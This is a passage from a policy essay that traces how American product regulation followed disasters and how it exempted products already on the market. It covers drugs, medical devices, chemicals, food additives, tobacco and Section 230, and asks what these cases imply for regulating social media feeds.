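The cause was unusually easy to establish. The product was new, only one company made it, and patients died within weeks of taking it. Sudden kidney failure is rare in children with sore throats. Other patients had taken sulfanilamide safely as tablets, which pointed to the liquid. The pharmacologist Eugene Geiling then tested the ingredients on animals and confirmed that the solvent had caused the deaths. Frances Kelsey was one of the students who helped him, as Gaw (2015) describes in *Drugs that will take little lives*.

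The FDA had very weak legal grounds for seizing Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. It made 25 seizures for misbranding, because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and the product contained no alcohol. Had Massengill called it a "solution", the agency could not have brought any charge. Watkins, the chemist who formulated it, killed himself. The company paid fines of $26,100, and its owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

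### What the deaths changed

Copeland soon introduced a separate bill on new drugs. It banned interstate shipment of any drug "not generally recognized as safe for use" unless its maker held an official finding that the drug was not unsafe. The Senate passed it in May 1938 without debate. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, and a House committee added it to the main bill. Law notes that none of the earlier bills had required approval before sale. Cavers thought the Elixir might well have reached patients even if Congress had passed one of them.

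The new clause went through quickly, but the other disputes continued. In early 1938, with the deaths still recent, Congress gave control of food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. Apple growers then held up the main bill because they wanted courts to be able to reconsider the government's limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. The secretary of agriculture warned that their amendment would be worse than keeping the 1906 law. The growers got a weaker version of it, and Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25.

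Cavers remembered very little public interest in the bill, although most histories say that a public outcry forced Congress to act. He wrote that most people never knew what Congress was considering, and that five months after the law passed, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. People may have been horrified by the poisonings without connecting them to a bill that the newspapers hardly mentioned. Cavers had seldom doubted that some law would pass, and on his account the Elixir mainly affected what the law contained.

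The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gave the FDA a new power, though not yet the one it has today. A company had to submit evidence that its drug was safe, but it could start selling if the agency raised no objection within 60 days, so officials had to find any problem before then.

### Why most tragedies change nothing

A much larger poisoning seven years earlier had produced no new law. In 1930 tens of thousands of Americans lost some of the use of their legs after drinking "jake", an extract of Jamaica ginger. It was legally a medicine, but many people bought it for its alcohol during Prohibition. Two partners in a Boston firm had adulterated it with an industrial chemical. They received fines and probation, and one later went to prison. A victims' association that claimed 30,000 members sought federal compensation without success. As *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* explains, neighbors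 blamed the victims for drinking jake, and many victims blamed themselves.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines what separates the two cases. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and Gisela Sin observed that scholars constantly say new regulation follows disasters but have hardly examined the claim. A law that comes after a disaster may have had other causes, and even if the disaster mattered, somebody still had to get the law passed.

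In their account, officials and campaigners had to present deaths in 15 states as a single event with a single cause. They then had to persuade people that the cause was a gap in the law, when people might have blamed a careless chemist or the patients themselves. It also helped that a bill was already before Congress and that its supporters were organized.

The Elixir deaths could easily have had as little effect on the law as the jake poisonings. Newspapers at first played them down as a case of Black Southerners taking a treatment for venereal disease, according to the Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later book on the FDA. Then Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, released a photograph of Joan Nidiffer, a white six-year-old from Tulsa. Her mother had sent it to President Roosevelt with a letter describing how the girl died. Wallace included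 both the letter and the photograph in his report to Congress, and argued that a better law would have prevented the deaths.

Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, made the same argument. He told the public that the agency had to act on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He also listed other recent drugs that had killed or injured people, such as the diet drug dinitrophenol, which had blinded some users. Those injuries had come one at a time over several years, and Congress had not acted on them.

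According to the review of his book in Asterisk, Carpenter concludes that the agency and its allies in Congress did more to produce the law than the disaster did. That is hard to establish from one case. Jake and the Elixir differed in many ways besides the publicity. For example, the jake victims were breaking the spirit of an unpopular law, while the Elixir victims were following their doctors' orders. The agency could hardly have got an approval clause through the Senate without debate if nobody had died. It is safer to conclude that the deaths were necessary for that clause in 1938 but not sufficient.

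There are many later examples of crises without much regulatory change, and of the reverse. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest mass shootings and Hurricane Katrina as examples of the first. They also point out that Congress set up its acid rain program in 1990 without any crisis.

### Thalidomide and the rule on effectiveness

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry. His main concern was prices. He thought companies charged too much and made minor changes to old drugs so they could sell them as new. By the summer of 1962 his bill was failing.

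Meanwhile, a West German company had been selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies in Europe and elsewhere. The defects became apparent several months after the mothers took the drug, but they were normally so rare that doctors in Germany and Australia noticed the cluster and asked the mothers what they had taken.

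Kelsey was now a medical officer at the FDA, and the American application had come to her in September 1960. The applicant was a subsidiary of Richardson-Merrell, formerly the Vick Chemical Company, which had fought the FDA's seizure powers in 1935. Kelsey was not satisfied with the safety data and was worried by reports of nerve damage in adults. Each time the 60 days were about to run out, she told the company its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. The company withdrew the application after the birth defects became known, but it had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for "experimental" use.

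In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Kefauver's staff had leaked it to the reporter to rescue the bill, as Asterisk recounts from Carpenter's book. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and in October Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments.

The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required a company to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The proof had to be "substantial evidence", which the law defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. A company also had to wait for the FDA's decision, whereas before it could sell a drug if the agency didn't object in time. The amendments also gave the FDA more control over clinical trials.

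The 1962 law's requirement that drugs be proven effective had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. A stubborn official had used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market on safety grounds. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that myths about the episode led the FDA to obstruct many useful drugs for decades. The logic of their criticism has force, because a near miss on safety is not evidence for a rule on effectiveness. The disaster supplied the votes for the 1962 law, but the reason for the rule was a real and older problem, which Congress had failed to solve with the Sherley Amendment in 1912.

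### What the 1962 rules cost

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 drug amendments reduced the number of new drugs in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the earlier size of the drug market, then predicted how many new drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the amendments. His model predicted about 41 a year, but the actual number was about 16.

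The shortfall in new drugs could have benefited patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing drugs that didn't work, so if the amendments had kept many of those off the market, new drugs after 1962 should have held their sales better than earlier ones. He found little sign of that. He then used sales and prices to estimate what patients had lost by having fewer new drugs. After subtracting the savings on ineffective ones, he estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug spending.

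This estimate depends on the predicted 41. Peter Temin replied in *Taking Your Medicine* (1980) that much of the decline came before the amendments, so they can't have caused that part of it. Thalidomide may also have made companies more careful regardless of the law, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries.

One way to separate these explanations is to compare the United States with a country that had the same science and the same scare but a different law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas did this in 1978 with Britain, which had tightened its safety checks after thalidomide but did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than American law was therefore reducing new drugs in both countries,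 and American law probably added to the decline. Steven Wiggins reached a similar conclusion in 1981 by comparing types of drugs that the FDA approved quickly with those it approved slowly. The law probably did reduce the number of new drugs, as Peltzman claimed, but by less than he estimated.

The patients harmed by such delays are as hard to identify as the people Banbar killed. Someone who dies because a good drug arrived two years late will never appear in a photograph sent to the president. Officials who delayed a good drug seldom faced identifiable victims, unlike those who approved a bad one, at least until people with AIDS organized in the 1980s and demanded faster access. This helps explain why Congress has kept approval regulation for so long, and it is a reason for caution about using visible victims to decide which rules are needed.

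### Cars and household products

About 47,000 people died on American roads in 1965, mostly one or two at a time. No single crash led to the federal car safety law passed the following year. Everyone knew that cars were involved in these deaths, but people disputed whether the cars' design was to blame.

Manufacturers and most safety campaigns blamed drivers for car crashes. Since the early 1950s, researchers at Cornell University had been collecting reports from police and doctors on how people were injured in crashes. They found that steering columns crushed drivers' chests, and that people were far more likely to die if a door burst open and they were thrown out. A car could be built so that more people survived a crash, even one the driver caused.

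Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought the evidence to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired private detectives to look into his personal life, and in March 1966 its president apologized to him at a Senate hearing. This made the book famous. So the car law did follow a dramatic event, but it was a scandal about a company's behavior rather than a deadly disaster.

Both chambers passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously. It let the government set standards for equipment such as seat belts and steering columns and required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards and don't need permission to sell a new model.

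Road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. Better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving account for part of this, and the rate had been falling for decades before 1966.

Household products followed much the same path. In 1967 Congress set up a temporary National Commission on Product Safety, which held hearings on products such as glass doors, rotary lawn mowers and toys. It reported in 1970 that incidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans at home each year, disabled 110,000 permanently and killed 30,000. The count included people who tripped on sound staircases, and the commission could not say how many of the injuries a safer design would have prevented. Congress still found the numbers persuasive and created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972. The agency can set standards, ban products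 and order recalls, but companies don't need its approval before they sell a product.

Congress was therefore willing to regulate large industries based on statistics, but it did so through standards and recalls. Of the cases here, only medicines got approval regulation, after investigators had traced a poisoning to one ingredient. If harm from platforms turns out to be real but diffuse, this history suggests that an FDA for social media would be hard to establish, and that safety standards comparable to seat belt requirements would be much easier.

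### Why harm from a feed is hard to trace

Suppose a 14-year-old girl becomes depressed after two years on Instagram. Depression is common at her age and has many causes. About nine in ten American teenagers use YouTube, according to the Pew Research Center, so she probably does too, and she quite likely uses TikTok and Snapchat. If she sleeps badly, the cause might be a video feed, messages from friends, a game, or just having a phone in bed. Her feed is also unlike anyone else's and changes daily, so a laboratory cannot test a sample of it as it could test a bottle of medicine.

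Comparisons of heavy and light users provide only weak evidence that social media harms teenagers, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for company. There is also no good comparison group of non-users. A teenager without social media in a school where everybody else has it may be unusual in other ways, and may be lonely because they are the only one without it.

Effects on public debate are even harder to prove, because people disagree about what a healthy debate would look like. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithmic feed changed users' political priorities. But *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports no significant effect on polarization after researchers switched tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months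 around the 2020 election. Both results may be right, since the experiments studied different services in different years.

### What the studies of mental health find

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early history. The site opened to one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared student health surveys at colleges that already had Facebook with surveys at colleges that didn't yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. This comparison captures the effect of a whole community joining at once, which an experiment on scattered individuals cannot do. But the users were college students, and the site had no short videos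 and, for most of that period, no news feed.

Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments, described in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They paid about 35,000 American adults to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and the rest for one. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations and seemed to come mainly from women under 25. Participants' expectations may account for some of the improvement, an objection Meta's spokesman raised against the company's own 2020 study.

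Most research on younger adolescents observes them over time without intervening. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. They compared each child with the same child in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between children, such as family background. When a child's social media use rose above that child's average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, with coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in the two later intervals. A rise in symptoms did not predict more use afterward, which counts against the idea that sad children go online more. Something else that changed at the same time, such as bullying at school, could still explain both increases.

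Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester studied nearly the same question in some 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14, over three school years, and got a different answer. They found no evidence that more time on social media led to more anxiety or depression a year later, for girls or for boys, according to results the university announced in January 2026. Both teams relied on children's own reports of how much they used social media, and such reports are often wrong.

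These teams disagree less than they seem to, because none found a large average effect, and the harm reported in some studies was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, whereas nine deaths were enough to reveal the harm in Tulsa.

A small average effect can still matter in a large population. Suppose that 10 percent of teenagers are above some threshold for depression, that scores follow a bell curve, and that social media worsens everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations. The share above the threshold would rise to about 11 percent. Among 25 million American teenagers, that would mean more than a quarter of a million additional cases, and no doctor could tell which cases social media had caused. The average effect may also combine severe harm to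 a few people with no effect or a benefit for many others. A jury can find that a platform harmed one young woman, as the Los Angeles jury did in March 2026, without contradicting any of these studies.

### Poison or traffic

Some harm on platforms is as easy to trace as a poisoning. When someone posts a fake nude image of a classmate, there is a victim, a file and a date. Congress responded to such harm with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent to their publication. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 after teenage victims campaigned for it. Carpenter and Sin's account would predict this, since the victims were sympathetic and the gap in the law was easy to explain.

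Harm to mood and sleep is more like road deaths, because it is spread thinly over very many users and can be seen only in statistics. But in 1965 it was obvious that cars were involved in crashes, while researchers still disagree about whether platforms play a part in these harms. Supporters of car safety also had decades of police records, and the Cornell team could inspect the wrecks.

Platform companies have the closest thing to those records, logs of what each user saw and for how long, but outside researchers mostly have to rely on surveys. The Consumer Product Safety Commission gets its figures from a sample of hospital emergency rooms, where staff record the product involved in each injury using codes that cover telephones but not the apps on them.

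## What late rules do with products already on sale

A legislature that acts late usually exempts products already on sale from the new rule or holds them to a weaker one, which is called grandfathering. The 1938 drug law, for example, required evidence of safety only for new drugs, so companies could keep selling the old ones without it.

Exemptions for existing products are a drawback of acting late, because a law passed before the first sale has nothing to exempt. Once a market exists, its products have makers, workers and customers who can write to Congress, while few people lobby for products that don't exist yet. A bill's sponsors can therefore win over opponents while giving up little by exempting existing products, and they have more opponents to win over when the market is bigger.

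Congress has made this bargain many times. It did the most lasting damage where new products could claim the old ones' exemption.

### Old drugs

The 1938 exemption was written narrowly. The FDA's *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011) explains that a drug kept it only if the label still made the same claims about the drug's use. A company that claims the exemption must prove that its drug qualifies, and the agency believes that very few drugs still qualify, because nearly all have changed in formula, dose or intended patients.

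In practice the exemption was much wider, because for years the FDA left these drugs and new copies of them alone. E-Ferol, a high-strength vitamin E injection, reached hospitals this way without its maker ever applying for approval. Beginning in 1983, investigators linked it to adverse reactions in about 100 premature babies, 40 of whom died.

A congressman then asked the FDA for a list of all drugs on sale without approved applications. The list covered 5,150 products in 1,524 pages, according to Citeline's *FDA's LIST OF DRUGS MARKETED WITHOUT APPROVED NDAs*. The largest group, about 2,400 products, was mostly pre-1938 drugs such as codeine and phenobarbital. In 2011 the agency still thought several thousand unapproved products might be on sale, counting each strength and version separately.

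Congress treated later drugs more strictly. When it added the effectiveness requirement in 1962, it told the FDA to review the drugs that the agency had approved since 1938 on safety alone. Thirty panels of six experts examined more than 3,400 products. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,050 of them, roughly three in ten, to be ineffective, so an exemption would have left many ineffective drugs on sale.

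A drug could stay on the market while its case was open, so the maker of a doubtful product had good reason to ask for a hearing. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) describes an FDA list from 2006 with 17 cases still pending. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision on a hormone combination in May 2026, more than 63 years after the law passed, and five cases remain open.

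The 1962 law shows that legislators can apply a strict rule to thousands of products already on sale, but that a review without a deadline can in effect exempt the companies whose products are least likely to pass.

### Devices that inherit an exemption

In 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women, Congress required premarket approval for the riskiest medical devices. Devices already on sale by May 28 of that year could stay on the market. This was unfair to newcomers, who would have to run clinical trials to compete with older products that had never been through any.

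Congress dealt with this by letting a company sell a new device if it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one. This route is called 510(k), after the section of the law that created it. The Supreme Court explained in 1996 that Congress wanted to stop the makers of old devices from monopolizing the market and to let improvements reach patients quickly.

The exemption for old devices thus became the main way to get a moderately risky new one onto the market. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reports that about a third of new devices came through 510(k) and only about 1 percent through full approval. Most of the rest needed no review. Clearance meant only that a new device was as safe and effective as an older one, which might itself be unsafe or ineffective because nobody had systematically tested the individual devices from before 1976. Even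 when devices used new technology, the FDA found 99.5 percent of those it ruled on between 2005 and 2007 equivalent to an older device.

A new device can also be compared with one the FDA cleared last year, which was itself compared with an earlier one. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced these chains for 77 meshes the agency cleared between 2013 and 2015. The chains went back seven generations on average, and 97 percent of the devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976. Of the 74 recent meshes with known predecessors, 12 descended from products that companies had recalled for serious flaws in design or material.

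A new mesh descended from a faulty one does not necessarily have the same fault. But when the FDA finally demanded full applications for one use of mesh, repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, the remaining manufacturers could not show that their products were safe and effective enough. The agency ordered those products off the market in April 2019.

The FDA's *515 Program Initiative* says that the agency also let more than 170 types of high-risk device through the lighter 510(k) route in the late 1970s, as a temporary measure until it could reclassify them or call for full applications. In 2009 it still had to deal with 26 of them, including metal-on-metal artificial hips. The manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. By then, about 93,000 people worldwide had received the hips.

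It's harder to say how the 510(k) route has performed overall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices and found that 27 percent of the fully approved ones had been recalled, compared with 11 percent of those cleared as equivalent. The comparison can't show whether the lighter route is better at keeping out bad products, because the fully approved devices include things like pacemakers, which are more dangerous to begin with and get more scrutiny afterward.

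The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing 510(k), although it saw no public health crisis and thought long use gave some confidence in the older devices. Fifteen years later, 510(k) is still the main route to market, as Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*.

### Chemicals, food ingredients and supplements

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made the largest exemption by number of products. It required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but let them keep making the roughly 62,000 already in commerce without testing them. The EPA could order tests or restrict an old chemical only if it already had evidence of a likely risk, which was hard to get without tests. Over the next three decades, the EPA required testing of about 200 old chemicals and restricted five.

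Asbestos was one of the five. The EPA banned most uses in 1989, but a federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that it was the least burdensome way to control the danger. In 2016 Congress removed that requirement and ordered the agency to work through existing chemicals, starting with the most worrying. In March 2024 the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still being imported and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it.

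The exemption for old chemicals may also have discouraged safer replacements. A company that invented a better solvent had to notify the EPA and risk delay, while its customers could keep buying the old one.

Food additives have needed approval since 1958, unless qualified experts generally recognize them as safe. This exception, known as GRAS, was meant for ordinary ingredients such as salt and vinegar, for which requiring trials would have been unreasonable. According to the FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, a long history of consumption by many people counts as evidence that a substance in use before 1958 is safe.

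Evidence from long use can miss a slow harm. Food companies treated partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, as safe partly because Americans had eaten them for decades. The oils raise the risk of heart disease, which is so common that no consumer or doctor could have traced a particular heart attack to margarine. The FDA withdrew their GRAS status in 2015 and gave most manufacturers three years to comply. Federal health officials had estimated that removing the oils could prevent as many as 7,000 deaths a year.

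New ingredients can use the exception as well. A company may decide for itself that experts would consider an ingredient safe, and start selling it without telling the FDA. In August 2026 the agency proposed making companies report these decisions, though they could still start selling before it replied (Henderson, 2026, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply*). Companies would file a shorter form for ingredients already on sale, and according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations*, they would not have to include safety data at first. The new rule would therefore contain its own exemption for products that came onto the market under the old one.

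Dietary supplement makers won their exemption through public pressure. In the early 1990s, manufacturers and health food shops warned customers that the government wanted to take away their vitamins, and Congress received an enormous amount of mail. *History of Federal Regulation*, an account by critics of the FDA, notes that the agency had been using its power over food additives to regulate supplements, and that the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 took this power away. Manufacturers need not notify the FDA about ingredients sold before October 15, 1994. For most newer ingredients, they must send the agency safety information 75 days before sale, but no official list exists of what was on sale in 1994, so it can be hard to tell which ingredients are new.

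The Act also required the FDA to prove that a supplement was unsafe before removing it. Ephedra, a stimulant that people took to lose weight, was an old ingredient. The agency proposed limits on it in 1997 after reports of heart attacks and strokes, but withdrew most of them when critics attacked the evidence. It did not ban ephedra until 2004, the year after a 23-year-old professional baseball pitcher took it and died. Meanwhile, customers kept easy access to thousands of products, most of which probably did them no harm.

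### Cigarettes and their substitutes

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 required FDA authorization for new tobacco products but exempted products already on the market on February 15, 2007. Congress barred the agency from banning all cigarettes. Tens of millions of Americans were addicted to them, and a bill that allowed such a ban could hardly have passed. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported the law. Competitors called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because it would make launching a rival brand so hard.

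Cigarette brands that were on sale by the 2007 cutoff date can stay on the market indefinitely without review, although cigarettes kill about 480,000 Americans a year. Electronic cigarettes had barely reached the country by then, so nearly all of them count as new and need review. The exemption therefore favors cigarettes over a product that is probably far less harmful to a smoker who switches.

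The FDA also created an informal exemption. It extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016 but let those already on sale stay on the market, and it kept postponing the deadline for companies to apply for permission to sell them. By 2019 more than a quarter of high school students reported vaping in the previous month. A federal judge then set a deadline, and in September 2020 companies submitted applications for more than six million products, far more than the agency could review quickly.

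### Reasons to leave old products alone

The best argument for exempting existing products is that people depend on them. In 1997 the FDA announced that levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone taken in tablets, needed approval like any other new drug. Many patients could not do without it, and no other drug was an adequate substitute. The agency gave companies three years to apply, later extended to four, and let them keep selling it in the meantime.

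Ending an exemption can raise prices even when it doesn't cause a shortage. Doctors had prescribed colchicine for gout since long before 1938. One company ran trials of the drug, won approval in 2009 and received a period of exclusive sales in return. The FDA later ordered the unapproved versions off the market, and the price rose from about 9 cents a tablet to nearly $5. The trials did help patients by showing that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high one and caused fewer side effects, but it is unclear whether that benefit justified the higher price.

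Agencies also have limited staff. In its *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the FDA assumes that companies have put about 2,000 ingredients into food on their own judgment, and that a full review takes about 63 hours. At that rate, about 70 people could review them all in a year. The agency estimates that requiring full notices for existing ingredients would raise the proposal's combined annual cost to companies and government from $10.5 million to $31.1 million. The higher figure excludes any new safety studies, but it is still very small compared with the more than $2 trillion the country spends on food each year. Lack of capacity was a better excuse for the EPA, which had 62,000 chemicals to deal with.

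Finally, a law with exemptions may be the only kind that can pass. If the 1938 bill had required proof of safety for every medicine in the country, the patent medicine makers would have fought much harder against it. An exemption that covers only unchanged products also shrinks over time as companies replace those products. If they replace 5 percent of the remaining old products each year, half will be gone in about 14 years.

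### A safety test for a changing feed

Suppose Congress required platforms to test new recommendation features for harm before release, but exempted existing ones. To comply, a video service with two billion users plans a three-month experiment that compares the sleep and mood of people who have a new feature with those of people who don't.

The company first has to know what counts as new. A drug is a fairly easy case because a change to the molecule makes a new drug. Medical devices are harder, since manufacturers keep making small improvements, and by the time a long study is finished the model may be out of date. A recommendation system changes faster still. Engineers adjust it all the time, and it also learns from what people watched yesterday, so its output changes even if nobody touches the code. (Legislators face a similar difficulty in defining an AI model as a regulated product.)

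If the law counted every change to a service as new, it would stop the service from improving and delay repairs, including safety repairs. If it counted only visible features, such as autoplay or a new tab for short videos, the company could get much the same effect by changing how it ranks posts without changing how the page looks. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favor posts likely to start conversations among friends and family, a major change in what people saw that required no new visible feature.

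A definition based on effects would be better, but it could still miss small changes that add up. If the law required a test only for changes that increase the time teenagers spend on the service by more than 2 percent, engineers could make 50 changes in a year that each added 1 percent. Teenagers would then be spending about 64 percent more time there, and none of the changes would have needed a test. Medical devices have the same problem. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how the FDA's loose handling of key terms has allowed substantially altered and even novel devices onto the market as equivalents of old ones.

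Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new version with the one in use when the law took effect. The company would keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version, as platforms often do for their own experiments. Over several years the old version would become less useful as a benchmark, and regulators would have to choose a new one.

### Whom the exemption would favor

An exemption for existing feeds would help the companies that already have them. A startup would have to test its whole system before launch, while the video service could keep choosing videos for two billion people with a system that nobody outside the company had tested.

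The startup would be at a disadvantage even without the exemption. Detecting small average effects on mental health takes thousands of participants. The video service could enroll that many in minutes, but the startup might not have that many users.

How long the advantage lasted would depend on what counted as new. Under a strict definition, the video service would have to freeze its feed to stay exempt. It would soon lose users to competitors, so it would probably give up the exemption within months. Under a loose definition, it could keep the exemption for decades while replacing every part of the system.

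Congress could try to be fair to startups by copying the device law and letting them release any feed equivalent to one already in use. That would help competition, but it would also reward them for imitating the biggest platforms, including whatever made those platforms harmful. Exempting small services might work better, as long as the exemption ended when a service grew.

The alternative is to cover existing feeds from the start, as Congress did with drugs in 1962, but with a deadline. A platform might have two years to submit its tests, after which it would have to switch off any feature it hadn't submitted tests for. Lawmakers would also have to specify whether a feature stays on if the regulator doesn't decide in time.

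### Correcting products after release

Late rules for platforms have a large advantage over late rules for physical goods because they can quickly change products already in use. A platform's feed runs mostly on the company's own computers, so the company can change it for every user within days and has no unsold stock to throw away. A law that requires a safer steering column in new cars does not protect people driving old ones, and the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old. In 1937, FDA inspectors had to track down bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide one at a time.

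Software in physical products already offers some of this advantage, though regulators still have to find out whether a correction works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It quickly sent the fix to almost all of them over the air, so few owners had to visit a garage. A few months later, after more crashes involving updated cars, regulators began investigating whether the fix was adequate.

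Some effects would outlast the old software, as the political changes did in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. People who earn a living from videos made for one ranking system would also object to a new one, as cotton growers objected to rules on lard.

The technical argument for grandfathering is therefore weak for platforms. A regulator could let an old feed keep running while the company tested it, then require changes for everyone at once. But the company could reverse those changes just as quickly after an inspection. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognize an emissions test and reduce pollution only while the test was running. To guard against similar evasion, a regulator would have to keep testing the feed that ordinary users get.

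## Early legal protection for internet companies

In 1995, about one American adult in seven had internet access, and neither Google nor Facebook existed. In February 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which courts still use to decide many lawsuits against platforms. This early legislation mainly protected internet companies. People who want stricter rules for platforms therefore have to overcome an existing law, while the food reformers of the 1880s started with little federal law of any kind.

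### Two libel cases and Section 230

Section 230 was a response to two libel suits in New York. The digital rights group EFF describes the 1991 case, in which a court found that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for defamatory comments in one of its forums because it did not review them before they appeared. In 1995 another court ruled against CompuServe's competitor Prodigy. Someone had used a Prodigy message board to accuse the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy screened posts with software and had "Board Leaders" remove those that broke its rules. As the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* explains, the court decided that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher. (The head of Stratton Oakmont later went to prison for fraud.)

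After these rulings, the safest policy for an online service was to moderate nothing. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden proposed Section 230 to change that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), its main clause forbids courts to treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but not the service. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A service is still liable for what it creates, and the protection does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property or, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims.

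Section 230 was part of the Communications Decency Act, a law meant to protect children online. Other provisions of the Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down two of those provisions because they also restricted adults' speech, but Section 230 remained.

Later that year a federal appeals court read Section 230 very broadly. Shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an anonymous America Online user had advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and given Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads, received death threats and at one point an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to the company repeatedly. Under older law, a bookshop could be liable for a libelous book once it knew about the libel. The court refused to apply that rule online, and held that Section 230 barred suits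 over "deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content".

The court feared that services would otherwise delete any post that somebody complained about. This fear was reasonable, because deleting a post takes much less work than investigating it. But the ruling meant that services had no legal duty to remove harmful posts, even ones they knew about.

Other courts extended this protection to claims about how a service worked. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on Grindr, a dating app, to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it had no effective way to stop this. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2019 because the harm came from profiles that a user had written. The same year, in a case about Facebook's recommendation algorithms, appeals judge Robert Katzmann wrote that courts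 were applying Section 230 to "activities that were undreamt of in 1996".

Section 230 is an ordinary statute, however, so Congress can amend it. It blocks lawsuits and conflicting state laws, but Congress could also create a regulator for platforms without changing it.

### The 1997 policy of self-regulation

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published a framework for electronic commerce, a market it expected to be worth tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. The framework's main principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid new taxes and "unnecessary" regulation, partly because technology was changing so quickly that their rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". President Clinton told federal agencies to "encourage industry self-regulation wherever appropriate", according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential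 Documents (1997).

The framework's drafters understood that early decisions are hard to reverse, so they wanted countries to agree quickly to have no tariffs on digital products, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". They did not apply the same reasoning to self-regulation, which could also create vested interests.

When the framework was written, officials had little reason to foresee today's complaints about platforms. It dealt with payments, contracts, copyright and privacy, and no company yet ran a feed that learned from each user's behavior. The framework was only a policy, so any later president could have dropped it. In practice, it meant that agencies had to justify regulating.

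### The federal rules that exist

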